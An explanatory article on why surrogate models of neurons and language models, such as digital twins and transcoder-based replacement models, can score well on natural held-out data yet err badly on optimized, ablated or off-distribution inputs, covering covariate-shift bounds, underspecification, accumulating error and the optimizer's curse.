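# How Well Surrogate Models Predict Optimized and Off-Distribution Inputs Compared with Natural Held-Out Data

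## What is a surrogate model, and what does its score on held-out data measure?

A surrogate model is a model that researchers fit to the input-output behaviour of another system, the target, and then use in its place when the target is slow, expensive to run or hard to inspect. Researchers usually first test the surrogate on held-out data, meaning data not used to fit it. If it predicts those data well, they run experiments on it instead of on the target, which are called in-silico experiments. The test normally uses ordinary photographs or text, but the experiments often require images or internal states that ordinary data rarely produce. A good score on the test therefore doesn't establish how far to trust the experiments.

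For example, Lad, Franke and colleagues (2026), in *Letting the Neural Code Speak*, tried to describe in words what single neurons in the macaque visual cortex respond to. They used digital twins, deep networks that predict how particular recorded neurons respond to arbitrary images, for 438 neurons in V1 (the first visual area of the cortex) and 205 in V4 (a mid-level area). For each neuron, they ran 1.2 million photographs through the twin and kept the 15 with the highest predicted response and the 15 with the lowest. A language model condensed captions of these photographs into a short description of the neuron's preference, and an image generator produced new pictures to fit the description. The twin also predicted the responses to the new pictures, which were never shown to a monkey. Any conclusion about those pictures therefore depends on how accurately the twin predicts responses to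 images made to excite or suppress one neuron.

In a second example, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) examines how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small production language model from Anthropic, completes the sentence "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". The researchers built a substitute for parts of the model out of units called features, many of which correspond to a recognizable concept, and traced how the features influence one another on this prompt. In the substitute, features for Dallas strengthen features for Texas, which combine with features for capitals to make "Austin" a more likely completion. The substitute therefore predicts that suppressing the Dallas features should weaken the Texas features but leave the features for naming a capital mostly unchanged. The researchers then suppressed the Dallas features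 in Haiku itself to test this prediction.

The two fields need surrogates for different reasons. A neuroscientist can record from a neuron for only a limited time, showing it perhaps several thousand images, and uses a surrogate to predict its responses to many more. Researchers can run a language model on any input as often as they like and inspect all its internal numbers, but those numbers mean little to a human reader. They use a surrogate because it is easier to understand, and they can test any of its predictions on the original model.

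### Building a digital twin

To build a digital twin, researchers record the activity of many neurons with electrodes or a microscope while an animal looks at natural images or video. They then train a network to predict each neuron's response from the stimulus. A single neuron rarely yields enough data to fit a deep network on its own, so the standard design has a core that all the neurons share. The core turns the stimulus into visual features, and a small readout for each neuron combines those features into one predicted response.

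The plainest version, set out in *Parallel Backpropagation for Shared-Feature Visualization* (2024), borrows its core from a convolutional network with earlier training on images. The image passes through this network up to a chosen layer, where the activations form a vector a, and the predicted response is the dot product

ŷ = ⟨a, w⟩.

Training adjusts only the weight vector w. The larger a visual feature's weight, the more the predicted response rises with that feature. A feature with zero weight has no effect on the prediction.

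Other groups train the core on neural data too. In a design by Lurz and colleagues, which *V1T* (2023) summarizes, the animals share a convolutional core and each has its own readout. The readout learns one image position for each neuron and predicts the neuron's response as a linear combination of the core's features at that position alone, which keeps the number of parameters per neuron small. Because neighbouring neurons in V1 respond to neighbouring parts of the scene, the readout also uses each neuron's location in the cortex to help estimate this position.

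A model that predicts responses to video needs a core with memory. In *Beyond Neural Activity Prediction*, Lima, Beyeler and colleagues (2026) trained digital twins of mouse V1 on recordings from three mice running freely in an arena. Each input is a clip of five grayscale frames sampled 48 milliseconds apart. A visual encoder processes the frames, a recurrent unit carries a state from one frame to the next, and a separate readout for each mouse predicts the neural activity in the following time bin.

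Once trained, the twin is a function that returns a number for any array of pixels of the right size, including arrays unlike anything in the training set. The number alone does not indicate whether an array resembles the training data.

### Transcoders and replacement models

A transformer, the usual kind of language model, keeps a running vector called the residual stream for each token (a word or a piece of one). Its attention layers move information between token positions. Its MLP layers (for "multi-layer perceptron") process each position separately, and both kinds of layer add their output to the residual stream. The neurons inside an MLP layer are hard to interpret because a single neuron tends to activate on many unrelated concepts. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, trained a wider layer to do the same job with only a few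 of its units active at a time. This is a transcoder. Given the MLP's input x, it computes

z = ReLU(E x + b)

ŷ = D z + c

where ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. Each entry of z is the activation of one feature. The matching row of E, the feature's encoder, determines which inputs activate it, and the matching column of D, its decoder, determines what it adds to the output. Training leaves the language model untouched and minimizes

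‖MLP(x) − ŷ‖² + λ‖z‖₁.

The first term rewards an accurate copy of the MLP's output. The second penalizes feature activity, which drives most features to zero on any given token. λ sets the relative weight of the two terms.

Because it contributes to one layer only, this is a per-layer transcoder, or PLT. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, mainly use a cross-layer transcoder, or CLT. Its features take their input at one layer and contribute to the reconstructed MLP output of that layer and of all later ones. If a(k) stands for the feature activations at layer k, the reconstruction at layer ℓ is

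ŷ(ℓ) = D(1→ℓ) a(1) + D(2→ℓ) a(2) + … + D(ℓ→ℓ) a(ℓ)

and training minimizes the squared error summed over all layers, again with a penalty on activity. Language models often amplify the same piece of information in layer after layer. One cross-layer feature can stand in for that whole series, which shortens the chains a researcher has to read, though it also gives the surrogate a different causal structure from the original.

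Replacing all the MLP layers with transcoders, and leaving attention unchanged, gives a replacement model that predicts the next token for any prompt. The transcoders were trained on activations from the original model, but in the replacement model each one receives activations that the imperfect transcoders before it have already altered. Ameisen and colleagues describe these inputs as off-distribution, which means that the training distribution would rarely or never produce them. This happens even on ordinary prompts, and the errors can compound from layer to layer.

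### The local replacement model

To get closer to the original model, researchers build a separate surrogate for each prompt, called the local replacement model. They run the original model on the prompt and store its attention patterns (the weights that determine how much each token position draws on each other position) and its normalization denominators (the numbers that divide activations to keep their scale in check). They also store the transcoder's error at every layer and position, e = y − ŷ, where y is the MLP's actual output. The local replacement model uses transcoders in place of the MLPs, holds the attention patterns and denominators at their stored values, and adds each e back in as a constant. Diagrams of the model show these constants as error nodes, which affect later features but take no input from any feature. Nobody can interpret these nodes.

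Freezing the attention patterns and normalization denominators removes every nonlinearity except the features' own activation functions. The input to any feature is then a sum of contributions from earlier features, token embeddings and error nodes, and a researcher can calculate each contribution exactly. Hanna and Ameisen (2026) point out in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* that these contributions leave out any influence a feature has on where the model attends. Linear operations don't need to be frozen. In normalization, *DifFRACT* (2026), which applies the construction to an image-generating diffusion model, therefore fixes only the denominator and recomputes the mean on every run, since subtracting a mean is linear.

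Both models start from the same token embeddings, and the first layer uses the stored attention pattern, so attention gives the same result in both. The transcoder then produces ŷ and the error node adds y − ŷ, which gives y, the original MLP's output. The residual stream entering the second layer is therefore identical, and the same argument applies to every later layer, so the models' outputs match exactly. The transcoder's quality does not affect this match, which would be just as exact with random weights, although the error nodes would be larger.

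The guarantee holds for that prompt when nothing is perturbed. If a researcher shifts the input of one MLP from x to x + δ, the original layer's output changes by MLP(x + δ) − MLP(x). The output of a per-layer transcoder with its error node changes by ŷ(x + δ) − ŷ(x), because the constant error e cancels. Experiments have to test whether the two changes agree. Ameisen and colleagues use the term mechanistic faithfulness for how similarly the two models respond to such perturbations. They compare the local replacement model to a Taylor approximation, which matches a function at one point and becomes less accurate farther away.

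### The held-out score

Write f for the target system, f̂ for the surrogate, and P for the distribution that the training inputs came from. For a loss function L that measures the gap between a prediction and the truth, the quantity that validation aims at is the expected loss

R = E[ L( f̂(x), f(x) ) ], with x drawn from P.

Researchers estimate R by averaging the loss over natural held-out data, which are inputs from P not used in training. They hold these inputs back because a surrogate that had only memorized its training examples would do badly on new ones. But the held-out inputs still come from the same distribution as the training inputs, and the average weights each kind of input by how often P produces it. A low R therefore does not by itself bound the error on inputs that P almost never produces.

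The score therefore depends on P, and calling P "natural" doesn't fully specify it. Lad and colleagues built their V1 twin from recordings made with grayscale images and their V4 twin from recordings made with colour images, so the two twins have different natural distributions. For a transcoder, x is an activation vector rather than a prompt, and P is the distribution of activations the original model generates when it processes a body of text. The test set can be narrower still. To compare a replacement model's top prediction with the original's, Ameisen and colleagues drew prompts from a public text collection and kept only those where the original predicted the next token correctly but with less than 80% confidence, which removes the trivially easy cases.

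Digital twins are usually scored by correlation. Because a neuron's response to the same image varies, experimenters show each test image repeatedly, average the responses, and compute the Pearson correlation between these averages and the twin's predictions across the test images. A freely running mouse never receives exactly the same input twice, so the twin's predictions have to be compared with individual responses instead. Like an average loss, the correlation depends on P, because it is computed from averages over the same inputs. It also ignores scale. If a neuron fires 10, 20 and 30 spikes to three images and the twin predicts 1, 2 and 3, the correlation is 1.

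Noise limits the score that even a perfect model could reach, and this limit is the noise ceiling. Let S be the variance of the neuron's true mean response across images, and N the variance of its noise from one presentation to the next. If the noise is independent between presentations, an average over n repeats has variance S + N/n, and a model that knew the true mean exactly would correlate with that average at

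√( S / (S + N/n) ).

If a neuron's noise variance N is three times its signal variance S, the ceiling is 0.5 on single presentations and about 0.89 with twelve repeats. A raw correlation of 0.5 could therefore come from a perfect model or a mediocre one, so many researchers divide the score by the ceiling. The ceiling also depends on the test images. A neuron's variability usually grows with its firing rate, so a ceiling estimated on ordinary photographs may not apply to an image that drives the neuron unusually hard.

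Transcoders copy a deterministic function, so they need no noise ceiling. The common measure for them is the normalized mean squared error, also called the fraction of variance unexplained:

Σ‖y − ŷ‖² / Σ‖y − ȳ‖²

where ȳ is the mean output over the test data. Zero is a perfect copy, 1 is no better than always predicting the mean, and values above 1 are possible. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, call this reconstruction and keep it apart from replacement, which concerns the language model's final predictions once the substitute is in place. The distinction matters because later layers are more sensitive to some directions of the residual stream than to others. A large error in a direction that they ignore costs a great deal in reconstruction and nothing in the final prediction, and a small error in a sensitive direction can do the opposite.

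Researchers score replacement in several ways. Dunefsky and colleagues swap a transcoder in for one MLP layer and measure how much the model's next-token loss rises. Shabalin and Piotrowski use the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two models assign the same probabilities to every next token and grows as those probabilities diverge. The easiest measure to understand is top-token agreement, the share of prompts on which the replacement model and the original rank the same token first. It is also coarse, since both models can rank "Austin" first while one gives it a probability of 0.9 and the other 0.3.

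### Inputs made for experiments

In-silico experiments would have limited use if they only repeated the natural test set. Their inputs differ from natural data in several distinct ways.

Parametric stimuli are the oldest kind of synthetic stimulus. Vision scientists have long used gratings, patches of striped pattern and fields of moving dots because a few numbers describe each one completely. Lima and colleagues showed their twins full-field gratings at eight ranges of orientation, a striped target flashed against noise, and clips of drifting dots, all of which were absent from the training data. A full-field grating contains a single orientation and a single spatial frequency, whereas a natural scene mixes many of both. Pictures from an image generator, such as those of Lad and colleagues, are also synthetic, but they can pass for photographs while differing from them in their fine statistics.

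Optimized inputs are found by searching for a high, low or otherwise specified prediction. The best-known example is the most exciting image, or MEI, the stimulus that a twin predicts will activate a given neuron most strongly. To find it, researchers start with an arbitrary image, compute how the predicted response would change with each pixel, move the pixels a small step in the direction that raises it, rescale the image to a fixed contrast, and repeat. Without the rescaling, the search could often raise the prediction just by increasing contrast. The resulting image can combine pixels in ways that no camera would record. Screening a large collection of photographs avoids this, but the selected images are still chosen for their predictions. They are therefore subject to what decision theorists call the optimizer's curse, in which the chosen option tends to turn out worse than its estimate.

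Steering and ablation can take a network off-distribution even when the prompt is ordinary, because they change its internal activations. Steering adds a direction or feature to the activations, and ablation removes one. Hanna and Ameisen gave Qwen-3 models the sentence "Someone who handles financial records is", which should continue with "an", as in "an accountant". To test whether features for "accountant" help produce the "an", they set those features to zero, which turns the activation vector z into z′, and added D(z′ − z) to the output of the corresponding MLP in the original model. Where the model had failed, they instead raised such features to five times their usual activation. Lindsey and colleagues clamped features to negative multiples of their original values. A transcoder feature's activation is never negative, so no prompt could put it in that state.

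How unnatural a perturbed activation is depends on the perturbation's direction as well as its size. To test the local replacement model, Ameisen and colleagues changed activations at single token positions in three ways: adding random directions, adding a feature's encoder vector, and perturbing a feature in an earlier layer and letting the effect spread. They consider the third closest to natural data. Random directions may fall in dimensions the model hardly uses, and encoder vectors are by construction the directions to which the replacement model is most sensitive.

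Adversarial probes are inputs built to make a surrogate fail, or to make two models disagree. A search for outright failures needs the target's response to every candidate. These responses are easy to get from a language model, but with a neuron each candidate uses up recording time. Searching for the inputs on which two surrogates' predictions differ most needs no new recordings, and wherever the predictions differ, at least one surrogate must be wrong. Adversarial probes may look ordinary, but unlike natural held-out data, they were picked for the size of an error or a disagreement, the quantity that the held-out score averages over.

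## Why can a model with low average error be badly wrong on an input made for an experiment?

The held-out score is the surrogate's average error over the natural distribution P. An experiment draws its inputs from a different distribution, Q, and the average error under Q can be far larger. This happens when the surrogate relies on a relationship between input variables that holds throughout the natural data but not in the experiment.

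### A worked example with two variables

Suppose that the target system's output is y = x1 and that a second input, x2, has no effect on it. In natural data x1 has mean 0 and variance 1, and x2 equals x1 plus independent noise ε with a standard deviation of 0.1, so the two inputs are almost copies of each other. Training yields the surrogate

ŷ = −x1 + 2x2.

Substituting x2 = x1 + ε gives ŷ = x1 + 2ε, so the error on natural inputs is 2ε, with a mean square of 4 × 0.01 = 0.04. Since y has variance 1, the held-out R² (the share of the output's variance that the predictions account for) is 1 − 0.04 = 0.96. The surrogate gets this excellent score even though it has the wrong sign on x1 and gives its largest weight to x2, which has no effect on y.

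The surrogate correctly predicts 2 for the ordinary input (2, 2). If we ablate x1 by setting it to 0, the surrogate predicts 4, while the target outputs 0. A researcher who ran this experiment on the surrogate would conclude that removing x1 doubles the output, when it actually reduces it to 0.

Optimization gives a worse result. Suppose the search covers all inputs of length 3, a constraint much like the fixed contrast of an MEI. Because the surrogate is linear, its output is largest in the direction of its weight vector, (−1, 2), which has length √5. Its maximum is 3√5, or about 6.7, at roughly (−1.34, 2.68). The target's output there is −1.34, so the input predicted to excite the target most suppresses it. The target's optimum is (3, 0), where the surrogate predicts −3.

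In natural data, the difference x2 − x1 has a standard deviation of 0.1. It is 2 at the ablated point (20 standard deviations) and about 4 at the optimized one (about 40). The surrogate's error is 2(x2 − x1) everywhere, so it is small near the line x2 = x1, where natural inputs lie, and grows in the direction in which they hardly vary. The prediction also rises three times as fast in that direction as along the line, so the search moves that way. Choosing the highest of many noisy predictions adds another bias, but the errors in this example arise without it.

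With noise-free responses, ordinary regression would find y = x1 exactly from two natural inputs. Noise makes the problem realistic. Consider the family of surrogates

ŷ = x1 + a(x2 − x1),

where a = 0 is the truth and a = 2 is the surrogate above. The held-out R² is 1 − 0.01a², so every a between −2 and 2 scores at least 0.96, yet the predictions for the ablated point (0, 2) range from −4 to 4. If the recorded responses have a noise variance three times the signal variance, the standard error of a regression estimate of a is √3 / (0.1√n). That is 2 with 75 natural trials and still about 0.3 with 3,000. More data would eventually settle the matter for two weights, but a deep network has far more weights, and natural images and activations hardly vary in many directions.

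### Two bounds on the error in an experiment

How much does a low natural error guarantee about Q? Let L(x) be the loss at input x, which is never negative, let p and q be the densities of P and Q, and write ρ(x) = q(x)/p(x) for how much more often the experiment uses x than nature does. Then

E_Q[L] = ∫ L q dx = ∫ L (q/p) p dx = E_P[ρL].

The average error in the experiment is thus the natural average with each input reweighted by ρ. Replacing ρ by its largest value gives the ratio bound:

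E_Q[L] ≤ sup(q/p) · E_P[L].

The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives another, since E_P[ρL] is at most √E_P[ρ²] · √E_P[L²]. The chi-squared divergence between Q and P is E_P[(ρ − 1)²], which equals E_P[ρ²] − 1 because ρ averages to 1 under P. Hence the chi-squared bound:

E_Q[L] ≤ √(1 + χ²(Q, P)) · √E_P[L²].

This bound can stay finite when ρ is very large in a few rare places, but it uses the average of the squared loss, which a few large errors can dominate.

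Both bounds are informative when Q stays close to P. If an experiment only selects a fraction α of natural inputs, ρ equals 1/α on the selected inputs and 0 elsewhere, and the two factors are 1/α and 1/√α. For half of all inputs, these are 2 and 1.4. The top 15 of Lad and colleagues' 1.2 million photographs are 1 in 80,000. Even if the whole collection followed the training distribution exactly, the error on those 15 could be 80,000 times the average without contradicting the held-out score. The error reaches this ratio bound when all of the surrogate's error falls on the selected images.

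Both factors grow without limit as the selection narrows to one point. They are infinite for a single optimized image, because a continuous distribution gives any single point a probability of zero. They are also infinite when the experiment leaves the support of P, the region where natural inputs can occur, because q is positive and p is zero there. Changing the surrogate's prediction at such a point to any other number would not affect its average error on natural inputs.

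The bounds can become infinite well before that. In the example, P has positive density everywhere, but if an experiment raises the noise in x2 from 0.1 to only 0.12, the ratio bound is infinite, because large differences between x1 and x2 become far more likely. The chi-squared bound is still finite and limits the mean squared error to 0.073, against an actual value of 0.058. It becomes infinite once the noise reaches about 0.14. An experimenter who wanted to separate the effects of x1 and x2 would vary them independently. With both at variance 1, the surrogate's mean squared error is then 8, or 200 times its natural value, and its R² is −7. An infinite bound means that a large error can't be ruled out from the natural score, but the error may still be small, since a correct surrogate has none under any Q.

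Statisticians study this problem as covariate shift, where the distribution of inputs changes but the relation between input and output stays the same. *Optimally tackling covariate shift in RKHS-based nonparametric regression* (Ma, Pathak and Wainwright, 2022) analyzes the cases where the ratio is at most B and where only its second moment is finite, which correspond to the two bounds above. For a model with D free weights and n natural training examples, the paper's error guarantee for ridge regression, a least-squares fit with a penalty on large weights, scales as B · D · log(n)/n. An experiment with B = 100 therefore needs roughly a hundred times as much natural data as one with B = 1 for the same guarantee. The best penalty also generally shrinks as B grows, so tuning it on natural held-out data will tend to make it too large for the experiment.

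The usual correction is to weight each natural example by ρ. According to *Nonparametric Goodness-of-fit Testing under Covariate Shift* (2026), Sugiyama and colleagues showed in 2007 that ordinary cross-validation can be biased under covariate shift, and proposed a weighted version. The weights make the estimate of E_Q[L] correct on average, but they also increase its variance, as Ma and colleagues note. Weighting can't correct the estimate if the natural data contain nothing like the experiment's inputs.

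### Underspecification

Because features are correlated in natural data, many functions fit that data equally well. Experiments are designed to break those correlations. A researcher ablates a feature, for example, to separate its effect from the effects of the features that normally accompany it. Surrogates that fit natural data equally well can disagree on the resulting inputs. Similarly, a transcoder may match the MLP it replaces on every natural activation and still compute a different function.

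In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) describe a general machine learning problem they call underspecification, in which a training procedure could return many predictors with similarly good held-out performance. They distinguish this from training data that reward a misleading cue. For instance, some skin-cancer classifiers relied on the ink marks that doctors draw around suspicious lesions. Ink predicts cancer in such data, so a model that ignored it would score worse, and all models trained the same way should share the fault. When training is underspecified, a sound model and an unsound one score similarly well, and something as arbitrary as the random seed can determine which one the researcher gets.

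The genetics study by D'Amour and colleagues closely resembles the two-variable example. Many genetic variants are so strongly correlated that researchers group them into clusters and use one variant from each to predict a trait. The team built 1,000 linear predictors of eye pressure, each using a different selection of variants from the clusters. The predictors performed about equally well on held-out British participants, but their performance varied far more on people from other backgrounds. The rank correlation between performance on the two groups was only 0.135, so choosing the predictor with the best held-out score would hardly have helped with people from other backgrounds.

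In the same work, D'Amour and colleagues theoretically analyzed simple neural networks that differed only in their random first-layer weights and had indistinguishable errors on natural data. Adding the same small shift to every test input, chosen to hurt one network, tripled that network's error but barely changed the error of an independently drawn network. Each network therefore had its own weak directions, in which a small shift greatly increased its error. A search for an MEI follows the gradient of one surrogate, so it can find that surrogate's weak directions, even though random changes of the same size would probably miss them.

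In *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models*, Khanzadeh, Platnick and colleagues (2026) prove a lower limit on the error of any method that learns only from observation. Suppose two possible targets agree on everything that natural data can contain but differ on a fraction d of the experiments. Any surrogate's error rates on the two targets add up to at least d, so it is wrong about at least one of them on at least d/2 of the experiments. Collecting more natural data doesn't lower this limit, because no natural example distinguishes the targets.

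They also measured the effect on images of three handwritten digits. The correct label is whether one of the last two digits is at least 5. The first digit determines which one to check, the left if it is below 5 and the right otherwise. In the training images, digits of 5 or more were always reddish and smaller ones greenish, so a rule based on colour gave the same labels as the rule based on shape. Convolutional networks trained on up to 60,000 such images made no errors on held-out images. When the researchers recoloured a single digit or swapped it for one on the other side of the threshold, the networks disagreed with the shape rule on 26% of the edited images, because they had learned the colour rule.

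Underspecification also affects comparisons between models. *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority* (2025) adds the variation between random seeds to a statistical model of medical-imaging comparisons. With this variation included, more evidence is needed to claim that one model beats another.

### Error on a new input and error that accumulates

Some surrogates receive their own outputs as later inputs, which adds another source of error. Thümmler and Kuroda (2026), in *When a neural surrogate cannot accelerate a solver*, studied a simulation of a collapsing star in which a solver computes how neutrinos and matter exchange energy and momentum for every grid cell and time step. They trained a network to replace this solver, using calls from a log of 2.74 million. On held-out calls, the network's R² was 0.982 for the electron fraction (the number of electrons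 per proton or neutron) and 0.87 to 0.94 for the other quantities, but the live simulation crashed within two steps when the network replaced the solver.

The network was tested on records from a separate run of the original solver at a finer resolution. No prediction fed into another, so the test measured only the error on new inputs. The R² for the electron fraction stayed between 0.90 and 0.98, but it fell to between 0.06 and 0.32 for the change in energy and between 0.29 and 0.45 for the change in momentum. The original held-out score was also too optimistic because its training and test records came from a single run and included near-duplicates.

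The crash at the second step came specifically from the network's error in the matter's energy. The true change in that energy over one step is usually zero or tiny, and the network's error was about 5,500 times as large as the typical change. The simulation derives density from energy in a way that turned a 5% energy error into a hundredfold drop in density. R², like a transcoder's reconstruction score, does not measure how sensitive later calculations are to an error.

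Once the researchers computed the energy from the network's other outputs using a known physical law, the simulation lasted 102 steps. The remaining failure built up through feedback. If a network makes an error of size b in the same direction at every step, the total after n steps is about nb, whereas random errors partly cancel and grow only as √n. Thümmler and Kuroda found that errors with a consistent direction carried the simulation into states 73 times as far from the recorded data as recorded states were from one another. Entropy reached 62 in these states, compared with a real maximum of 7.8. The network was even less accurate there, which sped up the drift. Training on records from all the grid cells did not prevent the crash, because no real run reaches such states.

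Single-step error didn't predict which network would last longest. Across fourteen networks, its rank correlation with survival time was −0.04 after controlling for whether each network had trained on a narrow or broad set of cells. All the live runs used one code and one star, so the speed of the failure may be specific to that simulation, but the risk exists elsewhere too. Tao, Xu and You (2025), in *Toward Trustworthy Digital Twins in AI Agent-based Wireless Network Optimization*, warn that a simulated wireless network with accurate one-step predictions can still mislead a control policy trained in it.

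A digital twin that maps one image to one response doesn't feed its predictions back in as inputs, so only its error on new inputs matters. In a replacement model, errors compound, but only over as many steps as the model has layers.

### What makes transfer reasonable

Low error on natural held-out data implies low error on inputs made for an experiment only under some further assumption. *A causal framework for distribution generalization* (2020) proves that assuming the target function is continuous is not enough. For any surrogate and any size of error, some continuous target fits the natural data perfectly but gives the surrogate at least that much error outside the data's support.

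A correct functional form can be enough to prevent such errors. Two linear functions that agree on all natural inputs agree everywhere, provided that natural inputs vary in every direction. In the two-variable example, the noise ε supplies that variation. If x2 equalled x1 exactly, a researcher could not distinguish x1 from −x1 + 2x2 with any amount of natural data, even knowing that the target was linear. Similarly, *Estimating Unbounded Density Ratios* (2025) reports that if a parametric model (one with a fixed set of parameters) is correct, ordinary maximum likelihood on natural data is optimal in the worst case under covariate shift, with no reweighting.

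Even a model with the correct functional form can predict badly if the data don't determine its parameters. D'Amour and colleagues simulated an epidemic, then fitted the same model they had used for the simulation to the early infections. Early on, infections grow at the rate β − 1/D, where β is the transmission rate and D is how long a person stays infectious, so many pairs of values fit equally well. Two fits that agreed on the early data predicted peaks that differed by orders of magnitude. Surrogate models of visual cortex can't be given the correct form on purpose, because nobody knows it. Researchers do know the exact form of a language model's MLP, but they give the transcoder that approximates it a different form to make its features readable.

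Smoothness limits the surrogate's error close to the data. If the target and the surrogate each change by at most K per unit of distance, and they agree at a natural input a distance δ away, their predictions can differ by at most 2Kδ. In the example, the ablated point (0, 2) lies about 1.4 from the natural input (1, 1), where the two functions agree. The target's slope is 1 and the surrogate's is √5, so the error can be at most (1 + √5) × 1.4, or about 4.6. The actual error is 4. The bound is too loose to be useful at that distance, and a deep network can have much steeper slopes. *Engression* (2023), which proposes a regression method for extrapolation, describes the theoretical understanding of extrapolation for nonlinear models as "quite limited".

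Wide training coverage changes P. If a fraction α of the training and test inputs come from the experiment's distribution Q, then q/p is at most 1/α, and the ratio bound becomes finite. Suppose x1 and x2 vary independently in one-tenth of the example's inputs. The average error under Q is then at most ten times the held-out error. The faulty surrogate's R² on the new test set would be about 0.16 instead of 0.96, so the test would reveal the fault. Khanzadeh and colleagues saw a similar benefit when they gave one digit in ten a random colour. With enough training images, the networks' error on edited images fell from 26% to 3%.

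Added training inputs help only if they break the correlation that misleads the surrogate. Thümmler and Kuroda tried to improve their network by training it on two resolutions of the simulation together, but its R² for the change in energy fell from −0.08 to −0.92 on dense regions held out of training.

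## Why does picking the input with the highest predicted response make the prediction too high?

A surrogate's predictions are too high for some inputs and too low for others, and these errors may average out to zero over natural data. When a researcher picks the image with the highest prediction from many candidates, it usually ranks first partly because the neuron responds strongly to it and partly because the surrogate overestimates the response. Its prediction is therefore too high on average, even if the surrogate has no overall bias. This happens even when the researcher only screens natural photographs. A search that constructs new images can also produce kinds of images for which the surrogate is systematically wrong, which is a separate and often larger problem.

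### The optimizer's curse

In *The Optimizer's Curse*, Smith and Winkler (2006) analysed the effect for people who choose between options using estimates. Suppose that n options have unknown true values μ_1, …, μ_n, and that an analyst produces an unbiased estimate V_i of each, meaning that the average of V_i over repeated analyses would be μ_i. If the decision maker takes the option with the highest estimate, that option is on average worth less than its estimate. Smith and Winkler call the average difference the expected disappointment.

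The proof takes one line, which Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, sets out. Let k be the chosen option and m the one that is truly best. Then

V_k − μ_k ≥ V_k − μ_m ≥ V_m − μ_m.

The first step holds because μ_m is at least as large as μ_k, and the second because V_k is at least as large as V_m. The true values alone determine m, so choosing m does not bias its estimate, and V_m − μ_m averages zero. The average of V_k − μ_k is therefore at least zero, and it is above zero whenever errors can give a different option the highest estimate.

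The argument doesn't depend on normal or independent errors, or on a particular number of options. *Optimizer's Information Criterion* (2023) reaches the same conclusion from Jensen's inequality, which implies that the average of a maximum is at least the maximum of the averages. The paper also relates the optimizer's curse to overfitting, because choosing the model that best fits a training sample means selecting for a fit to that sample's noise.

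Others had described similar effects earlier. Thaler (1988) credits the winner's curse to Capen, Clapp and Campbell, three engineers at the oil company Atlantic Richfield who wrote about it in 1971. When several companies bid for the same oil field, the one that most overestimates its value tends to win. Thaler suggests auctioning a jar of coins to a class. The average bid will probably be well below the jar's value, but the winning bid will exceed it. Smith and Winkler took the idea of "postdecision surprise", the gap between an outcome and its estimate, from Harrison and March (1984). *The Optimizer's Curse* also cites a 1974 note by K. C. Brown on bias in revenue estimates for investment projects.

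*The optimizer's curse* (2026), a blog post by a statistician who published related work in 2007, points out that the choice may still be the best one available even though its estimate is too optimistic.

### How large the excess is

Suppose that all n options have the same true value and that their errors are independent and normal with standard deviation 1. The expected disappointment is then the average maximum of n draws from a standard normal distribution. The maximum is below v only if every draw is, which has probability Φ(v)^n, where Φ is the cumulative distribution function. Differentiating this gives the density of the maximum, whose mean is

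κ_n = ∫ v · n · Φ(v)^(n−1) · φ(v) dv,

where φ is the normal density. *Order statistics for normal distributions* (2022) gives a general version of this integral, which has to be evaluated numerically. The result is about 0.85 for 3 options, 1.54 for 10, 2.51 for 100 and 3.24 for 1,000. For very large samples, Balakrishnan, Rychtář and colleagues (2024), in *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function*, offer the formula (0.2069 ln(ln n) + 0.942)⁴. It gives about 4.90 for 1.2 million, the number of photographs that Lad and colleagues screened for each neuron.

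Disappointment is greatest when the options have equal true values, because error alone then determines which one is chosen. Smith and Winkler also considered three options with true values −Δ, 0 and Δ. Their paper understated the disappointment in this case, and *Correction to The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) gives the corrected numbers. At Δ = 1, which equals the standard deviation of the errors, the disappointment is 0.54 rather than the 0.22 first printed. At Δ = 3 it is 0.07, because the best option is chosen 98% of the time.

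The excess is also smaller when the errors are positively correlated. For example, two equally good options might each have an estimate that is equally likely to be one unit too high or one unit too low. If the errors are independent, at least one estimate is too high 75% of the time, so the higher one exceeds the truth by 0.5 on average. If the errors are always the same, the average excess is zero. A twin probably makes similar errors on similar images, so a thousand frames from one video should produce less excess than a thousand unrelated photographs.

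### A surrogate with a good score

Suppose a digital twin predicts a neuron's mean responses to natural images. In rescaled units, the true mean responses μ follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The twin predicts V = μ + ε, where the error ε is normal, independent of μ, and has standard deviation 0.5. The predictions have variance 1 + 0.25 = 1.25 and standard deviation 1.118. Their squared correlation with the true responses is 1/1.25 = 0.8, which would be a very good score.

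If a researcher screens 1,000 images, the highest prediction is on average 3.24 × 1.118, or about 3.62. True differences between images account for 80% of the variance of the predictions, so the neuron's mean response to the chosen image is on average 80% of the predicted value, or about 2.90. The prediction is therefore about 0.72 too high on average.

| Images screened | κ_n | Highest prediction | True response to that image | Excess |
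|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.54 | 1.72 | 1.38 | 0.34 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 2.80 | 2.24 | 0.56 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 3.62 | 2.90 | 0.72 |
| 1,200,000 | 4.90 | 5.48 | 4.38 | 1.10 |

If h² is the share of the predictions' variance that comes from the true responses, and σ_V is the predictions' standard deviation, then

excess = (1 − h²) · σ_V · κ_n.

*The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) derives the same expression for language-model systems that propose changes to themselves and keep whichever change tests best. The paper relates the expression to the breeder's equation, which predicts how much of the selected parents' advantage their offspring will inherit.

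A researcher who only wants a strong stimulus loses little by relying on the twin. The best of the 1,000 images would produce a response of 3.24 on average, about 0.34 more than the twin's pick. The excess matters more when the researcher draws conclusions from the predicted values. The lowest of the 1,000 predictions is too low by the same amount, so the twin predicts a difference of 7.25 between the images it ranks highest and lowest, when the real difference is 5.80.

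### Correcting the prediction by shrinkage

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to treat each estimate as noisy evidence and combine it with a prior, meaning a distribution of the values that were plausible beforehand. If true responses have mean 0 and variance τ², and errors have variance σ², Bayes' rule makes the density of μ after seeing V proportional to

exp( −μ²/(2τ²) − (V − μ)²/(2σ²) ).

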